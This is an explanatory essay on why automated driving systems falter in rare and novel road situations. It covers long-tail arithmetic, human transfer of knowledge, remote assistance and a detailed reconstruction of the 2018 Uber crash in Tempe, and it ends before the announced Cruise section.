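# Why self-driving cars struggle with rare and unfamiliar situations that people handle

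## How a driverless car decides, and why rare situations add up

In a driverless car, an automated driving system (ADS) does the driving instead of a person. SAE, the engineering body whose vocabulary most of the industry uses, defines an ADS as hardware and software that together can do all of the driving on a sustained basis, even if only within set limits (reproduced in ANSI, 2018). Several companies now run driverless cars as taxis. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Waymo's safety page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. By the company's own figures, they crash much less often than people do.

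Yet the same cars get stuck, or drive where they shouldn't, in situations that most people work out at first sight, such as a lane closed off with cones, a police officer waving traffic through, or water across a road. The usual explanation is that people can apply their understanding of what they see to new situations, whereas the software has only what its training covered. To judge that explanation, we need to know roughly what the software does on an ordinary street and how often unfamiliar situations arise.

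### From sensors to a path

Suppose a driverless taxi is following a cyclist down a two-lane street, and a delivery van stands parked in the cyclist's way.

The car starts with a map. Before Waymo opens service in an area, it records the lane markings, stop signs, kerbs and crossings in detail, and the car compares this record with its sensor readings to work out exactly where it is. The map shows the street as it normally looks, so it doesn't include the van or the cyclist.

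A driverless car perceives its surroundings through several kinds of sensor. Lidar units send out laser pulses and time their return to build a three-dimensional picture. Radar measures distance and speed and works in rain and fog, while cameras pick up signs, lights and colours. Software combines all this into a description of the scene, such as a van stopped 40 metres ahead, partly in the lane, and a cyclist 25 metres ahead, moving at 5 metres per second. Using several kinds of sensor helps when one alone would mislead. A camera may pick up a stop sign in a shop window, and Waymo (2021) explained that lidar can help establish that the sign is only a reflection. Shape is not always enough to identify an object, though. Hundreds of mannequins stand outside the shops in the Fashion District of Los Angeles, and Waymo (2020) warned that a car could mistake them for pedestrians who want to cross.

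The software then predicts how the scene will change over the next few seconds. The cyclist might swing out round the van, brake behind it or hop onto the pavement, and the software assigns each path a probability (for example, 85% for swinging out). Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that a system which overestimates the chance of dangerous behaviour by others will drive too timidly, and one which underestimates it will fail without warning. Such behaviour may have a probability of around one in a million, so even a tiny absolute error in the estimate can be fatal.

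The planning system then chooses the car's path and speed. Here the sensible plan is to slow down, leave the cyclist room to move out, and pass once the oncoming lane is clear. The car repeats this sequence constantly, so if the cyclist brakes instead, the next forecast will no longer show the cyclist moving out, and the plan will change.

### Limits, stops and remote help

Makers also decide in advance which roads, speeds, weather and times an ADS is approved to drive in. These limits are called its operational design domain, and a maker can tighten them. For example, Waymo suspended its commercial freeway rides in November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

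Even within those limits, a car may reach a point where it cannot or should not go on. It then tries to reach a minimal risk condition, meaning it is stopped or parked. Waymo's cars carry a second computer that brings the vehicle to a safe stop if the main one fails. A car can also stop because the scene is too unclear. It may later resume by itself, or staff may have to come and drive it away, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024).

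A car that can't resolve a situation alone can use remote assistance before giving up. Remote staff answer its queries or suggest a path but do not steer it, and SAE's terminology distinguishes this from remote driving. In Waymo's example, a car encounters an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site and sends a question about which lane they are meant to close. The assistant looks at the camera feeds and answers. In harder cases, the assistant can draw a suggested path. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the car keeps control throughout and can reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

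In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, objects to comparing remote assistance to phoning a friend. Koopman argues that today's robotaxi services combine a computer with a human driver, and that outside very narrow limits they would not be viable without the human. The car has to detect that it needs help, and the remote assistant has to understand the scene, have time to act, and be right. If the car asks for the colour of a traffic light and gets the wrong answer, it cannot catch the mistake before it drives off. In Austin in January 2026, a robotaxi asked whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals and then improperly passed the bus. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, attributes the incident to the remote assistant. Koopman's argument is the stronger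 one here, because an automated driving system that can refuse advice still relies on it whenever it has too little information to decide alone.

### Separate modules or one network

So far, this section has described perception, prediction and planning as separate modules, each passing its result to the next. This makes the system easier to inspect, because engineers can check whether a cyclist was on the list of detected objects. But the planning module receives only what is on that list. If the categories are "pedestrian" and "vehicle", a pedestrian directing traffic is listed only as a pedestrian. An end-to-end model avoids this limit by using one trained network to turn sensor data directly into a driving path. Koopman thinks this produces sophisticated behaviour with less engineering up front. He also suspects, though he calls it speculation, that bad behaviour becomes harder to train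 away because nobody can identify the part that went wrong.

Many current designs are somewhere in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one in which the components pass each other learned embeddings, long strings of numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader, and engineers can train the whole chain together. The system also produces explicit objects and road layouts, and a separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. One component, intended for rare scenes, builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model of images and text. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the car could drive past based on geometry alone, but this component can signal that it should turn round or go another way.

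Other developers build vision-language-action models, which are driving models based on a network trained on images and text. These models can output reasons in text as well as a path. Developers also simulate driving that no car has recorded, using world models, which are networks that generate how a scene would look and change.

### Edge cases and the long tail

A well-trained system should have little trouble with a cyclist passing a parked van, because its training data will include many similar scenes. The long tail is harder. It consists of the many kinds of driving situation that are each rare but together common, and recorded material on them is thin. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset that Waymo released for research on end-to-end driving, contains 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours in total, of situations that each occur less than 0.03% of the time.

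Koopman compares the problem to a lottery. The results of a million Powerball tickets would almost certainly not include a grand prize, even though the grand prize is the reason people play. In the same way, a large set of driving data may not include the severe crashes that matter most.

People in the industry call a troublesome rare situation an "edge case". Koopman uses the term more precisely, for anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, however common it is in the world. Heavy parkas in summer qualify, and so do high-visibility vests if the test cars always avoided roadworks. His team once examined an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

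That example involves an unfamiliar attribute, but Koopman's more important observation is that familiar things can appear in a new combination. Any serious training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right response depends on how they are arranged. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The two images may look almost the same except at the foot of the pole. Similarly, a school crossing guard's paddle means "stay" only when the guard holds it out, not when it hangs at the guard's side.

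A novel situation is one that the system's training and testing did not cover, including a new combination of ordinary things. Each yes-or-no feature of a scene, such as rain, cones, a person in the road or a dead traffic light, doubles the number of possible combinations, so twenty features allow 2^20, or just over a million.

Koopman holds that if an ADS makes a mistake without an equipment fault, it has by definition met an edge case. This is useful for engineers because it stops a company from dismissing a failure as bad luck. But it also means that calling a situation an edge case restates the failure without explaining it. An explanation has to identify exactly what was new and why nothing the system had learned before helped.

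### How the numbers add up

An invented example shows how the long tail behaves. Suppose there are a million kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind on average once per billion miles. Any single kind is rare enough to reasonably ignore, but together they occur a million times per billion miles, or once every 1,000 miles.

Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles, somewhat less than Waymo's real total, and the company fixes each kind for good after one encounter. On average, the fleet will have encountered a given kind 0.2 times. If encounters come at random, the chance that it has missed that kind altogether is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. So about 82% of the tail is still unseen, and a never-seen kind turns up about every 1,220 miles, an interval only about a fifth longer than at the start.

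The general formula allows some kinds of situation to be rarer than others. If a kind occurs r times per mile on average and the fleet has driven M miles, the rate at which never-seen kinds still appear is the sum of r · e^(−rM) over all kinds. Common kinds soon add almost nothing to this sum. After 200 million miles, for example, the fleet has almost certainly already met a situation that happens once per million miles. A kind adds the most when r equals 1/M, which means it occurs on average once in the miles driven so far. As the fleet drives more miles, rarer kinds therefore become the main source of new situations.

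With the invented tail of a million equally rare kinds, the formula gives:

| Miles driven | Share of kinds never met | A never-seen kind appears about every |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 99% | 1,010 miles |
| 200 million | 82% | 1,220 miles |
| 1 billion | 37% | 2,720 miles |
| 6.9 billion | 0.1% | 1,000,000 miles |

At four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in early 2026, the last row is more than thirty years away.

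Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used a similar calculation to show that how surprises are spread across different kinds matters more than their overall rate. In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first world has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring every 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the car would meet each kind about ten times, and with luck engineers would fix them all. The second world has 100,000 kinds, each occurring every 100 billion miles. The same amount of testing would reveal only 1% of them, and even after engineers fixed all of those, the car would still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Early in testing, engineers couldn't tell from the failure rate which world they were in.

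A car in a situation it has never seen will often do something acceptable anyway, slow down, or ask a remote assistant for help, so these situations don't always lead to a crash. At one such situation per 1,220 miles, the fleet would meet about 3,300 a week, or about twenty an hour. Seventy remote assistants could easily handle that if the requests were evenly spaced and the cars always asked. But machine learning tends to be overconfident on unfamiliar input, as Koopman notes, so a car may not ask for help when it most needs it.

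The assumption that one encounter is enough is far too optimistic, because a network learns by averaging small corrections over many examples. Liu and Feng consider training in which only a fraction of the examples carries information about dangerous events. Under a simplifying assumption about the noise, they show that the variance of the averaged correction is at least one over that fraction times what it would be with the informative examples alone. If one example in a million is informative, the variance is at least a million times larger, and training needs about a million times as many examples for the same precision. Selecting the informative examples would help, but training needs near misses that the car handled correctly as well as crashes. Tech Brew reported that Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful.

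After a failure, a company may retrain the system. If the failure amounts to a safety defect, the company may also file a software recall, which formally notifies the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, of a defect that the company corrects by changing the software or limiting the car's use. Whether these repairs together make the car safe depends on how much each one fixes.

### What transfer would change

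In the table, the million kinds of situation are unrelated, so encountering one doesn't make the other 999,999 any more familiar. Some people think this is close to the truth. *What’s Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rare problems differ in kind, so patching one won't fix the rest and repeated patching never brings the failure rate near zero.

Suppose instead that the million kinds come from 500 underlying causes, with 2,000 kinds to each (invented numbers again). One cause might be a person overriding the normal signals, such as an officer raising a hand, a worker holding up a paddle or a firefighter waving cars back. A car would meet each cause, in one form or another, about once every 500,000 miles, or 400 times in 200 million miles. After about 3.5 million miles, it would meet a cause it had never seen only once per million miles. Reaching that rate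 took 6.9 billion miles when the kinds were unrelated.

All of that saving depends on transfer, which means using what was learned in one kind of situation to act well in another. The table's figures would still apply to a system that met the worker's paddle 400 times and learned only about paddles. Transfer can also be partial. If an ADS can handle nine in ten of the kinds of situation it has never seen, it meets one it can't handle every 12,200 miles instead of every 1,220. That is a large gain, but still a lot of trouble for a fleet that drives millions of miles a week.

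Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that a sixteen-year-old just out of driver's education has a kind of superpower, the ability to reason through unfamiliar situations. He said that driving by rote memorization takes hundreds of millions of miles of data, while reasoning about how people behave takes much less. Olson has a commercial interest because his company sells driving software, but the arithmetic supports his claim if the causes behind rare situations really are few and software can learn them as causes.

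Invented numbers can't show whether either condition holds. The failures recorded since 2018 are a better test of how much carries over from one situation to another. The most informative are those in which every object was familiar and only the combination was new, and those in which a company fixed a mistake in one setting and it recurred in another. A failure is weaker evidence against driverless cars if human drivers also went wrong at the same spot.

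## What people carry over to an unfamiliar situation

Ed Olson says sixteen-year-olds can reason through situations that no driving lesson covered. This assumes that drivers who meet something new can use knowledge that didn't come from driving. Suppose a mattress starts to lift off the roof of the car ahead. Few drivers have seen this happen, but most know that the wind will flip the mattress backwards, that cars alongside may swerve, and that the driver ahead probably hasn't noticed. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks people use knowledge this way all the time. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he describes people using a mental model of the world to plan in situations they have never faced.

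The mattress example involves physics, other people's intentions, and the causes behind what the driver sees. Psychologists have studied all three, though mostly with toy blocks, cartoons and handwriting.

### Physics, intentions and causes

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed people pictures of towers of ten blocks and asked how likely each tower was to fall. They compared the answers with a computer model built on a physics engine, the kind of software that makes objects fall and collide in video games. The model estimated each block's position with a small random error, because eyesight is imprecise, and then simulated which blocks would fall. It repeated this with different errors and averaged the results. The averages matched people's answers closely, with a correlation of about 0.9. A version without the random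 error did worse, because it rated barely balanced towers as safe when people did not.

The same model also predicted people's answers to different questions, such as which way a tower would fall, or which colour of block would mostly end up on the floor if someone bumped the table. This is a simple form of transfer, because the same knowledge served several tasks.

Researchers still disagree about whether people run simulations in their heads. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites experiments in which people relied on a shortcut that was good enough but rather inflexible. *Life and Understanding* questions how much the block experiments explain, since the model takes its equations from a ready-made physics library, which a brain doesn't have. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* favours some general-purpose ability, but allows that it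 could consist of rules, provided they describe how objects behave across many kinds of scene. For driving, that breadth matters more than whether people use simulations or rules. A rule about light, flat objects in a strong wind is more useful than one about mattresses, because it also covers plywood and cardboard.

This knowledge starts early. By about six months, according to *Human’s Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence*, infants expect solid objects and liquids to behave differently. Many adults still wrongly expect an object leaving a curved track to keep curving. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* argues that such errors matter little, because people's predictions are close to optimal for most practical purposes.

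A driver also has to work out what other people are trying to do. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people animations of a hungry student on a campus with two parking spaces for food trucks, the far one hidden by a building. In one animation, the student sees a Korean truck in the near space, walks past it to look round the building, finds a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Viewers tend to conclude that the student was hoping for the Mexican truck, which never appears. A computer model reproduced their ratings of what the student wanted by working backwards from the student's actions to the goal, on the assumption that the student acted sensibly given what was visible.

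Similarly, a pedestrian might step to the kerb, lean out to see past a parked van, and step back. A driver can tell that the person wants to cross and is waiting for a gap, even though their last movement was away from the road. But the experiment gave viewers a simple scene and plenty of time, so it doesn't show how much of this reasoning a driver manages at 30 miles per hour.

People can also learn from very few examples. Brenden Lake and colleagues argue in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) that people do this by building causal models, meaning ideas about how the thing in front of them came about. In an earlier experiment, described in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum showed people a single handwritten character from an unfamiliar alphabet and asked them to find the same character,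 in someone else's handwriting, among twenty. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, and a standard deep neural network 13.5% of the time. A program that treated each character as a series of pen strokes was wrong 3.3% of the time, so machines can benefit from causal models too. But the researchers had built into the program the fact that characters consist of strokes, and it is much harder to specify in advance what produces a street scene.

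The gap between people and machines was once even larger in video games. Samuel Gershman and his co-authors pointed out that the best game-playing systems of the time needed hundreds of hours on an Atari game, while people could play well within minutes. The gap has since narrowed considerably. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye and colleagues, 2021) described a system that passed the human benchmark on the median game after about two hours of play. The system learned a model of each game and used it to plan, roughly as Lake and colleagues had recommended. However, it started from nothing with each new game, and handling an unfamiliar street scene requires carrying over what was learned elsewhere.

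### Skill, rule and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how operators run industrial plants, divided behaviour into three levels in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Skill-based behaviour is automatic, like keeping a car in its lane. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored procedure to a situation the person recognizes, like stopping at a stop sign. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed in unfamiliar situations, where no stored procedure fits and the person has to work out a plan from a goal and a mental model of how things work.

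Missy Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, applied the scheme to automated driving. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) illustrates the knowledge level with a stop sign half covered by leaves. Drivers infer what the sign must be and then apply the usual rule. Uncertainty grows with each level, and Cummings adds a fourth, expertise, for cases such as several contradictory traffic signs, where a driver needs judgement because no rule settles what to do.

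Cummings argues that machine learning performs well at the skill level if the sensors work, but less well at higher levels, because it reasons only "bottom-up", from sensor data to labels. People also reason "top-down", using their expectations to fill in what they can't see. When snow hides part of a lane marking, they infer the rest. When a system fails in a case like this, engineers often collect more examples of it, which Cummings compares to plugging a dyke with a finger.

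Cummings's main driving example is a crash between a driverless shuttle and a lorry. The lorry was backing up very slowly to get more room, and its driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as another driver would. The shuttle stayed where it was and the lorry hit it. Cummings takes this to show that a machine without a suitable rule can't negotiate as people do. But she also mentions that the shuttle couldn't drive in reverse. Even if it had understood the lorry driver's intentions perfectly, it couldn't have backed up, so the crash is weak evidence about understanding.

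The stop sign hidden by leaves is a weak example today for a different reason. Waymo's maps include stop signs, so a car can look up where to stop when a person would have to infer it. The level of reasoning a task requires therefore depends on the information and practice the driver already has. For a learner in a first lesson, even staying in the lane takes conscious thought. Cummings was also writing before companies began building driving models on networks trained on images and text, so her claim that machine learning will be incapable of such reasoning for the foreseeable future needs testing against newer systems.

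Her scheme still identifies the hard cases well. No map contains the worker who turned up this morning with a paddle, and a rule about paddles doesn't help when the worker uses a flag. Even Mobileye, a driving-technology company long committed to conventional engineering, now treats this as a separate problem. Amnon Shashua, who runs the company, told investors in January 2026 about a new layer of software that interprets unusual scenes. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that the company's fast safety layer keeps the car from hitting a police officer who is blocking a lane. The new, slower layer is meant to recognize that the officer is giving an instruction and change the car's driving policy to follow it.

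The new layer may not be an example of knowledge-based behaviour, though. According to Schwiger, the system learns from an enormous number of simulated interactions, then recognizes similar situations. In Rasmussen's terms, that could be just a very large collection of rules. Whether it is more than that depends on how the system handles an interaction that the simulation never produced.

### Twenty hours or sixteen years

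LeCun has long used teenage drivers to argue that AI is missing something basic. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) reported his observation that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the best automated systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated practice runs. He repeated the comparison in *World Models* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University, where he asked why AI can pass the bar exam but can't learn to drive in 20 hours of practice.

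LeCun argues that people first learn a model of the world, largely by watching it, and then use it to predict what their actions will do. He wants machines to do the same. His "world model" would predict only what matters, unlike networks that generate realistic video for simulation, which he considers the wrong approach. In an interview with ZDNET, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he explained that a car should predict the path of a child running after a ball and ignore the leaves moving in the wind. LeCun has a commercial interest in this view. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) notes that his company, AMI Labs, had recently raised over $1 billion to develop it.

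One reply is that the teenager has had far more than 20 hours of training. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* writes that people are "fine-tuned on driving" after roughly two decades of pretraining. In machine learning, pretraining is a long first stage of training on broad data, and fine-tuning is a short second stage on a particular task.

LeCun's own slides support this reply. They estimate that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second. Multiplying these gives

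16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes,

which is slightly more than the text used to train a large language model. If we assume 15 waking hours a day after the age of four, a sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours. The driving lessons are then one part in 4,000 of the teenager's experience.

The size of the gap in experience between Waymo's cars and the teenager depends mostly on what counts as training, as a rough calculation shows. If we assume the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, their 271.3 million driverless miles took about 18 million hours. That is 900,000 times as long as the teenager's lessons, but only about 230 times as long as the teenager's waking life. If just 1% of the driving was informative, in line with what Laura Major said of Motional's data, the useful part comes to 180,000 hours, or a little over twice the teenager's waking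 life. These figures are only rough, because they leave out simulation and earlier test driving, and because a company doesn't necessarily train on every mile its cars drive.

So the comparison is poor evidence that brains have a vastly better way of learning, but it is still good evidence of transfer, because very few of the teenager's 80,000 hours were about driving. Playing with balls, crossing roads on foot and watching other people argue all help with driving later. An hour of robotaxi footage is much closer to the task, yet it may do little to prepare a car for the next unusual scene. The street also favours the teenager, because people designed road signs, paddles and hand signals for other people to understand. Some of what looks like human skill is therefore a result of that design.

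### How well new drivers use what they know

A teenager who has just passed the driving test is still not a good driver. McCartt, Shabanova and Leaf (2003), in *Driving experience, crashes and traffic citations of teenage beginning drivers*, surveyed American teenagers by telephone every six months through high school. The risk of a first crash was 5.3% in the first month after getting a licence and averaged 2.5% a month over the next eleven months. Mayhew, Simpson and Pak (2003), in *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months of driving*, found a similar drop in Canadian records, where the crash rate was about 40% lower by the seventh month.

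Young drivers learn little about gravity or human motives in six months, so most of their improvement must come from practice at driving itself, such as learning where to look and how much room to leave. Ordinary errors explain their early crashes better than recklessness does. McKnight and McKnight (2003), in *Young novice drivers: careless or clueless?*, reviewed reports of more than 2,000 crashes involving young drivers. Most resulted from errors such as failing to look properly or driving too fast for the conditions, and only a small minority from very high speeds or obvious risk-taking.

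Studies of hazard perception, the ability to spot danger before it develops, help explain why general knowledge isn't enough. *Using eye movements to evaluate effects of driver age on risk perception in a driving simulator* (Pradhan and colleagues, 2005) tracked where drivers looked in scenes with a hidden risk. In one, a lorry parked just before a pedestrian crossing could hide someone stepping out, so a driver who has thought of this will glance towards the front of the lorry. Novices looked in the right places about 35% of the time, drivers in their twenties about 50%, and drivers aged 60 to 75 about 66%.

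The novices surely knew that a lorry can hide people, but they didn't think of it while driving. A short lesson can help. In a later study on real roads, *Can younger drivers be trained to scan for information* (2009), Pradhan and colleagues found that young drivers who had completed a brief computer training program looked in the right places about 64% of the time, compared with 37% for untrained drivers. Diagrams on a screen changed where drivers looked on the road, which supports the claim that people transfer what they know. But the trained drivers still missed about a third of the hidden risks.

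Even a driver who understands a scene may not react in time. Marc Green (2000), in *"How long does it take to stop?"*, reviewed measurements of how long drivers take to notice something and get a foot on the brake. He estimated that this typically takes about 0.7 seconds when drivers expect to brake, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object suddenly moving into the car's path. Individual drivers vary widely. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 20 metres in 1.5 seconds, before it starts to brake.

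A driver can be good at understanding a scene but bad at reacting in time, or the reverse. The older drivers in the simulator were the best at anticipating hidden risks, though reactions generally slow with age. An ADS is often better at reacting than at understanding the scene. It watches in all directions and doesn't get tired or look at a phone, so it can brake promptly for a pedestrian it has detected. But it may mistake a row of parked cars for a queue and wait behind them.

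Understanding a situation early enough can make up for slow reactions. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road and slows down for the child who might follow doesn't need fast reflexes. In other situations, reaction time hardly matters. When an officer holds up a hand at a junction, a driver usually has several seconds to respond, and the difficulty is knowing what the gesture means. A fleet's overall crash rate therefore doesn't show whether its cars understand unusual scenes, because fast reactions and constant attention could keep the rate low even if the cars don't understand them.

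### Does driving need general understanding?

Some people think good driving takes very little understanding. After a Waymo car allegedly ran over a cat in San Francisco, the journalist Reed Albergotti wrote in Semafor that being a good driver doesn't take "really any kind of intelligence". The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more cautious. He says a self-driving car doesn't need general human-level intelligence, but he still considers the task very hard.

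LeCun partly agrees with them. He told ZDNET that "level-five" cars, which could drive anywhere a person can, are entirely possible without common sense if companies map the whole world, program responses to particular rare cases, and collect enough data to cover the strange situations. He expects the result to be brittle and eventually obsolete, which is more an objection to the method's elegance and lifespan than to its feasibility.

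The practical argument for this view is that a company can keep its cars to streets it has studied and add rules for whatever goes wrong, and a car can slow down or stop for anything it can't classify. For example, it can avoid hitting a mattress without identifying it. People also don't always handle the strangest cases well. In *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a forum discussion about whether driving is as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence, participants considered criminals who stop a car by standing in front of it. One commenter doubted that human drivers would handle this especially well.

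Engineers who prefer carefully built systems don't necessarily hold this view. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) argue in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving* that one giant end-to-end network is neither necessary nor sufficient for a self-driving car. They want a system whose choices regulators can inspect and whose repeatable mistakes engineers can fix at once. Their argument is about how to build the system and doesn't settle how much it must understand. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying cars safely at scale takes more than better AI, and that even the largest models still hallucinate, meaning they produce convincing but false output.

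Critics reply that training will never cover everything that happens on the road. An essay in Communications of the ACM questions whether the industry has the right technology for edge cases and suggests looking for new methods instead of forcing the current ones to fit. The concern is justified if each rare case needs its own fix. But a system might learn the causes that rare cases share without having anything like human common sense, and experiments are needed to find out whether more data can make this happen.

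Caution has limits too, because a car that is overconfident about an unfamiliar scene won't stop. Stopping is usually harmless on a quiet street, but it can also block a fire engine or leave passengers on a railway crossing. Telling these cases apart requires some understanding of what the scene means, from either the car or a remote assistant. If Koopman is right that today's robotaxi services depend on these assistants, a car may need little general understanding of its own only because a person can supply it when the car requests help.

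## Two pedestrian crashes: Uber in Tempe, 2018, and Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Two crashes show in unusual detail how an ADS can misread a street scene. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was walking across the road. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors largely owned, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped for an instant, and then drove on with her underneath. Investigators used the cars' recordings to reconstruct both crashes to within a fraction of a second, so we can ask how a person would have understood the scene at each step, and whether the software lacked understanding or simply had a design fault.

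### Tempe: a new label every second

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with the company's own experimental ADS. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March, the car was heading up North Mill Avenue, a wide road with street lighting, at about 44 mph. A woman pushing a bicycle began to cross from the left, where there was no marked crossing. The San Diego broadcaster KPBS (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49.

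The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, worked out what the software was doing as the car approached her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
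| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

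The sensors detected her in good time, but the software's predictions of her path were wrong. The software based each prediction on an object's past positions and a typical goal for its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow the lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions and treated it as new.

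The software never predicted that Herzberg would cross the road, though she was walking across it the whole time. Each time it gave her a new label, it discarded the record of her movement. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, parallel to the car.

The software had two faults, which news reports combined when they said the car hadn't recognized her as a jaywalking pedestrian. It never labelled her a pedestrian, but the right label alone might not have saved her. Away from marked crossings, the software didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross only from their movement, and only while the label stayed the same.

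### The delay before braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she had moved too far into the lane for that to work. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the most Uber allowed.

Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software would check that the hazard was real or the operator would take over. But the operator got no warning when the delay began, and the car covered about 19 metres before it ended. Even then, the design didn't allow hard braking just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

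A rough calculation suggests that the car would still have hit her without the delay. If the brakes had reached the system's limit immediately at 1.2 seconds, the impact speed would have been a little under 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to an extra 5 metres per second squared each second. With that limit, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

The Volvo's factory automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the standard car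 also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle, or slowed down considerably, in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organization.

An ordinary safety feature, without any understanding of why people cross roads, would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe. This is good evidence that the crash didn't result from a lack of human-like understanding.

### What an attentive driver would have done in Tempe

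The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos of operators at work. The NTSB also noted that people are very poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails.

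An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was just entering the lane to its left. According to the NTSB, a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment. Marc Green estimates that people typically take 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise, so most drivers would have stopped in time, but only narrowly.

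Herzberg also took a serious risk by crossing in front of an approaching car at night, where signs directed pedestrians to use the crossing further up the road. Her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her judgement.

A driver would have needed to infer only that something was moving across the road and would soon be in the car's lane, whether it was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. People remember how an object has been moving even when they change their minds about what it is. Uber's software discarded that history when it reclassified an object, but fixing this took only better tracking, not general intelligence.

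The crash also doesn't fit the idea of a long tail very well. The labels may have kept changing because a person pushing a bicycle is a combination of ordinary things, but people often cross roads away from marked crossings. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators were trained to watch for jaywalkers. The company knew about jaywalking but hadn't designed the software to expect it, so more driving would have made little difference without a design change.

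Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer delayed braking, even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash, and the braking could build up four times as fast as before. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, each car again carried two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

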